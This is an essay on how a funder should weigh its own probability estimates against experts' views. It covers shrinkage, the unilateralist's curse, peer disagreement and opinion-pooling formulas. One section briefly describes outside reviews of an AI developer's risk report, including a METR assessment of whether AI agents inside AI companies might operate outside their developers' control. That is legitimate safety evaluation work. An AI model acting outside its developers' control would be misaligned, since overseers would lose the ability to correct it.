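Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same formula to argue that donors shouldn't act on explicit expected-value calculations alone. His 2011 GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, was aimed at people who multiplied several guesses together and treated the product as the value of a donation. One argument of this kind was that preventing human extinction must be the best cause, because almost any chance of success would be so valuable.

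Karnofsky compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. The website BeerAdvocate builds this preference into its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to every beer. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. A donor who ranks charities by their estimated value alone would choose the charity with the higher estimate, even if much less evidence supported it.

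The correction can be much larger than people expect. Karnofsky takes a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which is close to 1/X when X is large, so a claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Someone who instead assumed a 99.99% chance that the action was worthless, however large the claim, would still value it at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X increases.

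Toby Ord, a philosopher, replied in the comments that Karnofsky had confused maximising expected value with calculating it badly. Ord agreed that raw estimates need correcting. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next one, because the population averages 100. But he argued that the corrected estimate is the expected value, and that the donor should maximise it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, answered that the difficulty is practical. He accepted expected value as a goal, but thought that people who write down probabilities and payoffs usually get worse answers than people who use good rules of thumb.

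Ord is right in principle that a donor with a sound prior needs no separate preference for strong evidence, because the prior already discounts rough estimates. But a sound prior is hard to find. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and nobody had the average for any of these groups. The spread matters as much as the average. Another commenter, David Barry, took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity at the edge of the top 5%. On that assumption, a typical charity would spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differed by a factor of 10.

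*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, develops this complaint. Smith and Winkler's remedy suits an organisation with a long record of its estimates and their results, but most funders have no such record, and some hazards are too new for anyone to have one. When the analyst tried to estimate the chance of seeing a computer emulation of a whole brain within a lifetime, he or she thought first of one in 10,000, then of one in 100, and settled on one in 1,000. One person's guesses in one sitting thus spanned a hundredfold range, as wide as the gap between the funder and the experts, so a prior based on such guesses can't correct much.

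GiveWell itself makes rougher corrections. It has multiplied its estimate for deworming by 0.13 to allow for the chance that the original findings wouldn't replicate. The same cut would reduce the funder's 2% to 0.26%, which is only just above break-even. Without a good record, the funder can at least work out how far it could cut its estimate without changing the decision, which here is a factor of ten.

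### When any one of several actors can proceed

An optimistic error is more dangerous when it would harm other people and several actors could each make it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each launch an initiative alone. If they all follow their own judgment, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, because one person who overestimates its benefits is enough to launch it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

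Suppose an initiative is harmful and ten actors each have a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If all ten relied on the same faulty report, their errors would coincide and the chance would stay near 10%.

To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each independent actor would have to cut their chance of error to about 1%. With normally distributed errors, they could do this by acting only if the estimated benefit was at least one standard deviation above zero. An actor who knows that nine others could have acted should therefore require a margin of safety that a lone actor wouldn't need.

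Schubert (2022), in an EA Forum entry on the subject, gives three examples: leaks about weapons technology, a single country's use of geoengineering against climate change, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The entry suggests that members of a group could decide together, talk before acting, or defer to the others. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Such conformity also has drawbacks, since people who ignored the majority have done a great deal of good. And when any one of ten actors can block a good measure, the most pessimistic one decides, so the same arithmetic leads to too little action.

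Most spending on safety doesn't carry this danger. If the funder's programme fails, the funder loses $20 million and nobody else is harmed. Having nine other funders makes it more likely that somebody will waste money, but it doesn't make this funder's bet any worse, except that their refusal to pay may be evidence about the programme. The funder needs the stricter test only if the programme could do damage, as research on defences against a pathogen might if it showed other people how to make the pathogen.

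### When the argument may be wrong

Shrinkage allows for errors in an estimate, but the whole argument behind the estimate might also be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientist who calculates the chance of a catastrophe has really calculated the chance given that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given a flawed argument) × P(flawed),

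where X is the catastrophe. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and puts the risk at 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so repeating the original calculation to more decimal places would be pointless. Ord and colleagues use a risk of 0.1% if the argument is flawed, which gives just over one in a million.

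A 0.1% chance is a low estimate of the risk that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. The physics can be wrong as well as the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

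Safety reports on particle accelerators have the same weakness. One analysis put the chance that an accelerator at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. After the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe that their planet has survived. This flaw turned out to be harmless, because their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year.

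In a later dispute about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No chain of human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable. The published analysis by Giddings and Mangano is more persuasive than the number because it offers three successive arguments, and the later ones apply even if the earlier ones fail. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

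Karnofsky objected to Ord and colleagues' claim that, even if their own reasoning had a 90% chance of being mistaken, a reader should still raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million. He saw this as the same flat discount he had criticised in arguments for extravagant charitable claims. Ord replied that the method is consistent with Bayes' rule, but that a normal prior is the wrong one for such cases. The formula follows from the laws of probability, so the dispute is about the numbers people enter, above all the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate. They also accept that a flaw doesn't always mean more danger. For example, dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel.

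The correction raises very low estimates a great deal and hardly changes moderate ones. It would bring the funder's 2% down to break-even only if there were a 90% chance that the funder's model was wrong and the programme worthless. But suppose the funder had started from Expert B's 0.1% estimate for the hazard, thought there was a 5% chance that the reasoning behind it was flawed, and put the hazard at 10% if so. The hazard's probability would rise to about 0.6%, and the chance that the money averts the loss would rise from 0.02% to 0.12%. That still wouldn't justify the programme, but it would if the chance of a flaw were about 9%.

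### An AI developer's judgement of its own risk

A company that publishes a low estimate of the risk from its own product may have made any of these errors, and it also gains if readers believe the estimate. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed that section of the report, using some unpublished material from Anthropic, and published its findings in May.

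METR found weaknesses in the argument. Some of the evidence came from a survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier work showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. The second objection is more serious because it concerns a route to harm that the argument left out, just as the Castle Bravo designers left the lithium-7 reaction out of their yield estimate. The judgement also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

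This was an outside check, but METR was examining Anthropic's argument, not producing its own. METR came closer to producing its own in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside AI companies might operate outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Outside review of Anthropic's own reports still isn't automatic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, had the authority to request an external review of the next Risk Report, in August 2026, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the Trust hadn't done so.

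## How much weight other people's estimates deserve

In the running example, the funder pays for the programme unless the weight on their own estimate falls below 9.1%. That weight is a third if the funder counts each expert as an equal, and zero if the funder thinks the experts simply know better. To choose between these weights, the funder has to judge how reliable the experts are on this question and how much information each expert's estimate adds to the others.

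### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that in virtually all cases, a person's own conviction should count for no more than the view of one "epistemic peer", meaning someone equally likely to be right about the question, and that experts' views should count for more.

His argument begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know about one of them. Adam still thinks it is 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree, has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. If they disagreed like this about 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by siding with one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 60% too. The average already reflects what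 Adam knows about leaf shapes, because he used that knowledge to reach 80%. If he uses it again to pull the average towards his own estimate, he counts it twice.

The case gets stronger with more people. If their guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, to about a third of one person's error with ten people and a tenth with 100. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and experts to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial. A funder who accepts that comparison should adopt the experts' 0.02%.

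Lewis argues that people who resist deferring to experts need to show that they would do better themselves. It isn't enough to point out, as they often do, that experts are biased or have been wrong before. If ideology distorts economists' views, it probably distorts amateurs' views as well, and the amateurs know less economics. He thinks that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus are wrong more often than not, though he gives no count to support this.

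The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2013) points out a problem for such views in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Not everyone believes that peers should split the difference, so by that rule anyone who does believe it should become less confident of it. Lewis admits that only a minority of the people he would consult on the question hold views like his. He exempts the rule from itself, concedes that this exception is inelegant, and notes that many other theories of belief also run into trouble when applied to themselves.

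### Equal weight and total evidence

Philosophers have mostly argued about the simplest case, in which two peers have the same evidence and disagree. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, on which each peer should think the other just as likely to be right. Elga imagines two friends watching a horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being the one who saw correctly. After 100 such disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70, and would conclude that they were the better judge without checking a single result. Elga considers this absurd, so he concludes that neither friend can reasonably be more than 50% sure of being the one who is right.

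The name "equal weight" is slightly misleading, because Elga's final version of the view also covers people who aren't peers. On this view, when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should be the one you would have given before thinking about the question, had you known the circumstances of the disagreement. If you knew beforehand that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you can favour your own answer on a hot day. You can also favour it if you calculate your share of a modest restaurant bill as $28 and your friend gets $280, because before doing the sum you would have said that an answer one of you found absurd was probably wrong.

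The funder can apply this test by setting aside the model behind the 2% and asking whose estimate would probably be closer to the truth if theirs and Expert A's differed by a factor of a hundred. They can use track records and training to judge this, but not the model's persuasiveness, because the model is what they and Expert A disagree about.

Thomas Kelly thinks that this throws evidence away. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he imagines two peers who study evidence that strongly favours a claim, but only one of them reads it correctly. Their opinions are roughly equal evidence for and against the claim. But the original evidence still favours the claim, so it should count as well. Kelly calls this the total evidence view.

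In Kelly's main example, a mathematician finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture, and one colleague after another independently declares it unsound. The mathematician should lose confidence, since even careful people sometimes make mistakes without noticing. After one rejection, the proof still counts for a great deal, but enough independent rejections would outweigh it. By then, Kelly and Elga would give the mathematician nearly the same advice.

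Kelly replies that the argument about the horse races works against people who favour themselves by a fixed margin in every dispute, but that on his view people may favour themselves only when the evidence really is on their side. This is a good answer in theory but hard to act on, because a funder who has misread the evidence can feel just as sure as one who has read it correctly. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that something close to equal weight must be right. Kelly's view helps the funder most where other people can check the evidence, such as a calculation or a record of past programmes, and much less with a 10% guess about a hazard that has never happened.

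### Treating an opinion as evidence

Even if two people are equally reliable, the midpoint between their estimates can be wrong. Lewis acknowledges this in a footnote, with an example from Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight and shows one to you and the other to a friend. You each see heads and report a 50% chance that both coins are heads, so the average is 50%. But either of you would have reported zero after seeing tails, so once you hear each other's reports, you should both be certain that both coins are heads.

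A Bayesian treats an expert's opinion like any other observation, and asks how likely the expert would be to hold it if the claim were true and if it were false. Those likelihoods depend on how the expert formed the opinion. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) gives an example. Carmen has an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles, and secretly marks one. She puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random, and shows the jar to Ivy, who counts seven white marbles and reports a 70% chance that the marked one is white. Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a fresh random draw and shows the jar to Zack, who also counts seven white marbles and reports 70%.

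Someone who hears both reports should be more confident than either expert. Before any report, the odds that the marked marble is white are 1 to 1. Ivy's report makes them 7 to 3, so it multiplies them by 7/3. The marked marble is the only one that Carmen deliberately kept in the jar, so Zack's report is independent evidence about it and multiplies the odds by 7/3 again. The result is 49 to 9, or 84%. In general, if the experts report y and z and the listener started at r, the answer is

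yz(1 − r) ÷ [yz(1 − r) + (1 − y)(1 − z)r].

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues had already derived a more general version in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016). They use "synergy" for cases in which several reports together justify more confidence than any one of them. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, this kind of rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

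Weatherson then varies how much evidence the experts share. If Carmen leaves some of her marbles in the jar for Zack, his report adds less, and if she leaves them all, his report adds nothing. In another version, one expert sees 20 marbles and the other sees only ten of those 20, but the listener doesn't know which of them saw more.

| What the experts saw | Both report 70% | One reports 50%, the other 80% |
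|---|---|---|
| Separate draws around the same marked marble | 84% | 80% |
| The same ten marbles | 70% | Impossible |
| One saw 20 marbles, the other ten of them | 70% | 80% |
| Simple average, for comparison | 70% | 65% |

In the right-hand column, the listener should give almost all the weight to the expert who reports 80%. The other expert is no more confident than someone who has seen no evidence, probably because they saw less of it.

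Weatherson concludes that pooling rules, which turn several probabilities into one by a fixed formula, are unsuitable for all three purposes people might use them for. They can't replace Bayesian updating, because a listener who can work out what the experts saw should use that evidence, and the formula may give a different answer. They can't check whether a listener's starting beliefs were reasonable, because the listener in the first marble case is reasonable and still ends up outside the range of the reports. They also aren't the best rough approximation, since he finds other shortcuts that come closer. For example, when one of two unequally informed experts has a clearly stronger view, the listener can adopt that view.

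When probabilities are as small as the funder's, the experts' starting probabilities make a big difference to the combined estimate. Suppose two experts with independent evidence each put the chance that the money averts the loss at 0.02%. If they both started from 1%, each has found strong evidence against the programme, and together their evidence lowers the chance to about one in 250,000. If they both started from 0.001%, each has found strong evidence in its favour, and the combined chance is about 0.4%, which is twice break-even. So two experts who would each refuse to pay can together have enough evidence to justify paying. Experts A and B disagree too much about the hazard and the programme for their evidence to be combined this simply, but the funder should still ask each of them what they thought before they looked into it.

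Weatherson's calculations work because the listener knows exactly how Carmen filled the jars. No funder knows this much about real experts, and each added expert roughly doubles the number of facts needed about how their evidence overlaps. The method also doesn't yet cover experts who know each other's estimates and still disagree, as experts in public controversies usually do. Some of Weatherson's own shortcuts use an average when nothing better is available. A funder who can't reconstruct the experts' evidence may still need to average their estimates, but should ask how the experts reached those estimates before choosing the weights.

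### What sets the weight

The funder should first check what each expert is an expert in. Elga notes that someone can be your peer in arithmetic and not in ethics, and the same applies to the two halves of the funder's problem. Suppose Expert A studies hazards and Expert B evaluates safety programmes. If the funder defers to each on their own subject, the hazard has a 20% chance and the programme a 20% chance of working, so the money has a 4% chance of averting the loss. If their specialities are the other way round, both chances are 0.1%, and the product is one in a million. The programme is worth $400 million in the first case and $10,000 in the second. (Taking estimates apart like this has its own dangers, which a later section covers.)

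It isn't always obvious which experts to defer to. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Choosing between them required some understanding of the physics, so even someone very modest about their own judgment would have had to rely on it partly.

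The expert may also not have seen what the funder has seen. Elga imagines a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You may trust her judgment completely and still not accept her 5%. You should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a guru, and writes the rule as

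P(H given that the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H given X),

where H is the claim, P is your probability and X is the information that you have and the adviser lacks.

Suppose the funder has unpublished results from a successful trial of the programme. Expert A, who hasn't seen them, gives the programme a 0.1% chance of working, but would raise that to 5% after seeing them. Since A puts the chance of the hazard at 20%, the money would then have a 1% chance of averting the loss, so A would support the programme. The funder should send A the results rather than guess A's reaction because, according to Lewis, most people who think they have decisive private evidence are wrong. The experts may already know about the evidence and consider it weak. If they see it and barely change their minds, the funder should probably give it less weight too.

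Agreement among many experts is much weaker evidence if they got their opinions from one another. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford almost all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. A student who copies a good teacher may be more reliable than one who works alone, but the student's opinion adds no evidence to the teacher's.

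Suppose 20 experts all report 0.02% and the funder's own estimate is 2%. If all 21 estimates get equal weight, the average is 0.11%, and the funder should refuse. Now suppose the funder had earlier mentioned the 2% to two colleagues, who adopted it, and counts them as two more independent opinions. The 2% now makes up three of 23 estimates, the average rises to 0.28%, and the programme looks worth paying for, although the only new fact is that two people trusted the funder. Copying can also distort the result in the other direction. If all 20 experts took their figure from Expert B, they amount to a single opinion, the average of that and the funder's own is 1.01%, and refusing would be a mistake.

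Experts seldom copy a figure outright. More often, they move partway towards the estimates of people they respect, which is harder to detect. In an example from Lewis, Beatrice starts at 40%, learns that Adam is at 80%, and moves to 60%. Charlie's own estimate is 40%. If he averages the three figures he can see (80%, 60% and 40%), he gets 60%, whereas the average of the three people's own estimates is 53%. Beatrice's revised figure gives Adam's estimate half the weight, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times and Beatrice only half a time.

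In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (posting as MichaelA, 2021) proposes a habit that would prevent this. People should keep their own impression separate from their all-things-considered belief, feel free to report the impression even when experts disagree with it, and say which of the two they are giving. They should base their decisions on the all-things-considered belief. For example, Aird's own impression is that people worried about human extinction should worry more about a permanent dystopia. Few people who have studied the subject agree, so Aird gives the idea less weight when choosing what to work on, but still mentions it so that others can take it into account.

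Lewis recommends the same division and says a person's own impression is usually more useful to publish. A commenter on Aird's post doubted that anyone can keep the two separate for long. A funder can more easily ask Experts A and B what they would think if they had never heard anyone else's view, although the experts may not know.

### How much room is left for one's own view

Richard Ngo objects to equal weighting in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (richard_ngo, 2022). He notes that for any of us, many other people look just as trustworthy from the outside. If each of them counts as much as we do, their opinions will dominate the average, and we should basically never make an important decision on our own view. Lewis accepts this. Elga agrees that if a person and 99 peers have all judged a question independently, the person's own view should count for only a hundredth. He finds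 this easy to accept in arithmetic, where someone whose answer differs from 99 others has almost certainly made a mistake.

Ngo thinks most people would find the result counterintuitive, but that is a weak objection to Elga's arithmetic argument. It matters more how often anyone has 99 independent peers. The Oxford philosophers might count as only a few independent opinions. Elga adds that real peers are rarer than they seem. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so she has reason to doubt Beth's judgment on abortion before they discuss it.

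Elga's reply lets people keep their convictions a little too easily. On his account, people tend to count as peers those who already agree with them. A funder who discounts everyone with a different view of the hazard will end up consulting only people who agree, and they probably share the funder's blind spots.

A small weight on the funder's own estimate can also affect the decision more than Ngo's objection implies. If the funder's 2% is averaged linearly with expert estimates of 0.02%, all weighted equally, the result still justifies the programme with up to nine experts. With ten, the average is exactly at break-even.

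Ngo also worries about circular deference, in which everyone defers to opinions that other people formed by deferring. Suppose the funder and Experts A and B all move to their average of 0.68% and report only that. A newcomer who asks all three will hear that the chance is more than three times break-even, even though two of them, by their own estimates, think the programme is worth a tenth of its price. The average is the same as before, but the newcomer can't see that anyone disagreed, or ask why.

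### One funder or many

In a reply to Aird, the commenter xccf defended acting on one's own impressions, at least in a large community. If everyone does this, xccf argued, the community's choices will reflect the full range of its members' views. Suppose 100 funders have equal budgets, and ten think project X is best while 90 prefer project Y. If they follow their own impressions, X gets 10% of the money. If they all adopt the same all-things-considered view, Y may get everything, even though the first money spent on X might do more good than the last money spent on Y.

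The commenter also argued that people understand their own models better than anyone else's. Someone who acts on another person's conclusion may later discover that this person wouldn't have thought the action very useful. People also tend to work harder on things they believe in.

Aird agreed with the points about understanding and motivation, but only partly with the one about the community. Alice may think X is more important but be far better suited to work on Y, and Bob may be in the opposite position. If they respect each other's judgment, it can be best for each to work on the other's favourite. An economy would do badly if everyone who thought physics was the most important subject became a physicist, whatever their talents. Aird also thought that some people should specialise in working out what the community ought to believe, since nobody can form a well-informed view on everything.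 The community can keep track of its uncertainty and spread its resources across several options. The commenter replied that this works only if people can see what others are already funding.

Aird's point about talent applies mainly to careers because, as he says, people's labour is much less interchangeable than their donations. The case for acting on one's own impression is therefore stronger for funders than for workers, provided that there are many funders and each can fund a different project or add a little to a shared one.

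The $20 million programme doesn't fit that description, because either someone pays for all of it or it doesn't happen. If several funders each follow their own impression, the most optimistic one decides the outcome, as with the unilateralist's curse. If one funder decides alone about a single programme, no one else's decisions balance out a mistake. Aird's rule of basing decisions on the all-things-considered estimate therefore suits this case better.

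Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who has a similar view about economics. Sumner argues for his own theories because the profession needs people to test the consensus, but he thinks an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy.

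## Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

With equal weights, the linear average of the funder's 2% and the experts' two estimates of 0.02% each is 0.68%, more than three times break-even. The other standard rule, averaging the log-odds, gives about 0.09% with the same weights, less than half of break-even. So even after the funder has decided how much weight to give each estimate, the choice of formula can determine whether the average is above break-even.

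### The two formulas

Suppose n people give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that add up to 1. The linear average is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

For the log-odds average, first convert each probability to odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). Then raise each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiply the results:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

The logarithm of the pooled odds is the weighted average of the logarithms of the individual odds, which is why many writers call the rule logarithmic or geometric pooling. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds, meaning the nth root of their product, where n is the number of people. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds gives the pooled probability.

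In an article on nuclear risk, Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the chance of a nuclear war in a year: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their linear average is 1.10%. As odds, the four estimates are about 1 to 70, 1 to 44, 1 to 255 and 1 to 249. Multiplying the four odds and taking the fourth root gives about 1 to 119, or 0.84%. The linear average is about 1.3 times as large, a difference that would change few decisions.

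The same steps have a much bigger effect in the running example. The funder's odds are 1 to 49 and each expert's are 1 to 4,999. The cube root of the product of all three odds is about 1 to 1,070.

| Rule, with equal weights | Pooled probability | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.68% | $68 million | +$48 million |
| Log-odds average | 0.093% | $9.3 million | −$10.7 million |

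The two rules' results differ more here than with Rodriguez's figures because the estimates are further apart. The funder's estimate is 100 times the experts', while Rodriguez's highest figure is less than six times her lowest.

Under the linear average, the programme is worth paying for if the funder's estimate has more than 9.1% of the weight. Under the log-odds average, the funder's estimate needs almost exactly half the weight, because the break-even probability is ten times the experts' figure and a tenth of the funder's, so it is midway between them on a logarithmic scale. If all three estimates keep equal weights, the funder's would have to be about 17%, not 2%, for the log-odds average to justify paying.

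Low estimates also affect the log-odds average more than the linear average. Suppose Expert B lowers their estimate from 0.02% to one in a billion. The linear average falls only from 0.68% to 0.67%, but the log-odds average falls from 0.093% to 0.0016%, which reduces the programme's expected benefit from $9.3 million to about $160,000. A single overconfident low estimate can therefore make the log-odds average far too low, just as a single overconfident high estimate can make the linear average far too high.

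### A single zero

If anyone with a positive weight reports a probability of exactly zero, their odds are zero, so the product is zero too. In the log-odds average, a single report of 0% therefore overrides any estimates between 0% and 100%, and so does a single report of 100%. If one person reports 0% and another 100%, the formula has no answer, and programmers have to choose one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasts by language models, uses 50% in that case. Under the linear average, a zero removes only that person's share of the total.

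The veto is sometimes right. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who start with the same beliefs about two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Each gives zero probability to the sequences they have ruled out, and heads then tails is the only sequence neither has ruled out. Geometric pooling over the four sequences gives it 100%, as it should. The linear average gives it a third, and gives another third to two heads, which the second person knows didn't happen. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that this is less useful than it looks, because someone who reports a probability for every sequence has revealed what they saw, and asking them directly would have been easier.

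An expert who gives a catastrophe zero probability has probably not ruled it out, and may just mean the chance is too small to bother with. The funder can ask for a number or replace the zero with a floor, but the choice of floor matters. With three equally weighted estimates, lowering the floor from one in a million to one in a billion cuts the pooled estimate to about a tenth.

### Updating before or after averaging

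Suppose the funder and both experts learn the result of a trial, and all agree that it is 100 times as likely if the money would avert the loss as if the money wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by 100. The funder can average the estimates after everyone updates, or average them first and then update the average.

| Rule, with equal weights | Update, then average | Average, then update |
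|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 23.7% | 40.6% |
| Log-odds average | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Averaging log-odds gives the same answer whether you update on shared evidence before or after averaging. Multiplying everyone's odds by 100 also multiplies the pooled odds by 100, because the weights act as exponents and add up to 1. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because to an outsider the group behaves like one person following Bayes' rule.

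Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, explain why someone might want a pooled figure that doesn't depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a company's product injures people, and the board is liable if its collective probability of such injuries was above some threshold. If the order mattered, the board could be liable under one order and not under the other, which seems arbitrary. Albert Madansky published a theorem in 1964 showing that a linear average of two people's probabilities avoids this problem only if one of them has all the weight, or if they agree on how likely the evidence was, or on how likely the claim is given the evidence.

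But Elkin and Pettigrew aren't sure that external Bayesianity is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert judges of a horse. Daniel thinks it very likely that the horse won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then learn that it won. Daniel now has the better record, so he should get more weight in an average of their views about today's race, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

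Changing the weights also removes the linear average's inconsistency. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that the two orders agree if we multiply each person's weight by the probability they had given to the evidence and rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the trial example, the funder had given the result nearly three times the probability that either expert had, so the funder's weight rises from 33% to 59%. With the new weights, the linear average of the updated estimates is 40.6%, the same as when we average first and then update. Raiffa's adjustment makes most sense if one person's model is right and the others are wrong. The weights are then the chances that each model is the right one, and evidence should change them.

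### Parts that don't add up

The linear average has its own kind of consistency, which Alex Mennen uses in *Average probabilities, not log odds* to argue against averaging log odds. In one example, three experts give probabilities for three events, exactly one of which must happen.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
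| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Linear average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Log-odds average | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

The log-odds averages add up to 97.4%, when they should add up to 100%. The log-odds average for "A or B" is 67.5%, although the separate averages for A and B add up to only 65%. Someone who treated the averages as fair prices would sell three tickets, each paying $1 if its event happened, for a total of 97.4 cents. They would then owe $1 whatever happened, a loss of 2.6 cents.

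This can't happen with the linear average, because if each expert's probabilities for the parts add up to their probability for the whole, the averages do too. This property is called marginalisation. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a proof that linear averages are the only rules that depend solely on people's estimates of the event in question and preserve any estimate they all share. By Madansky's theorem, a linear average can't also satisfy external Bayesianity unless it gives one person all the weight.

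The usual repair is to fix a list of outcomes, take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each one, and scale the results so that they add up to 100%. With two outcomes, this is the log-odds average. With Mennen's three events, it gives each event a probability of one third. But the funder gets 32.5% for A if they ask the experts only about A, and 33.3% if they also ask about B and C, even though the experts' beliefs are the same.

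When a commenter suggested this repair, Mennen objected that asking about B and C separately can raise the estimate for A but never lower it. The geometric mean for "B or C" is always at least as large as the sum of the geometric means for B and C, so splitting the alternatives can only increase A's share of the total. The funder would know in advance which way more detailed questions could move the estimate, which makes no sense if the estimate is supposed to reflect evidence.

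Rescaling geometric averages so that they sum to 1 can change a probability on which all the forecasters agree. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain, but one gives heavy rain a sixth and light rain a third, while the other reverses those two figures. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50%. Pooling over all three outcomes raises it to about 51% (Elkin and Pettigrew round it to 52%).

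The distortion grows as the experts disagree more. Suppose two pundits both give an outsider a 1% chance of winning an election, but one is 98.9% sure of the incumbent and the other is 98.9% sure of the challenger. The outsider's pooled chance is 1% if we pool only their estimates for the outsider, but nearly 14% if we pool their estimates for all three candidates.

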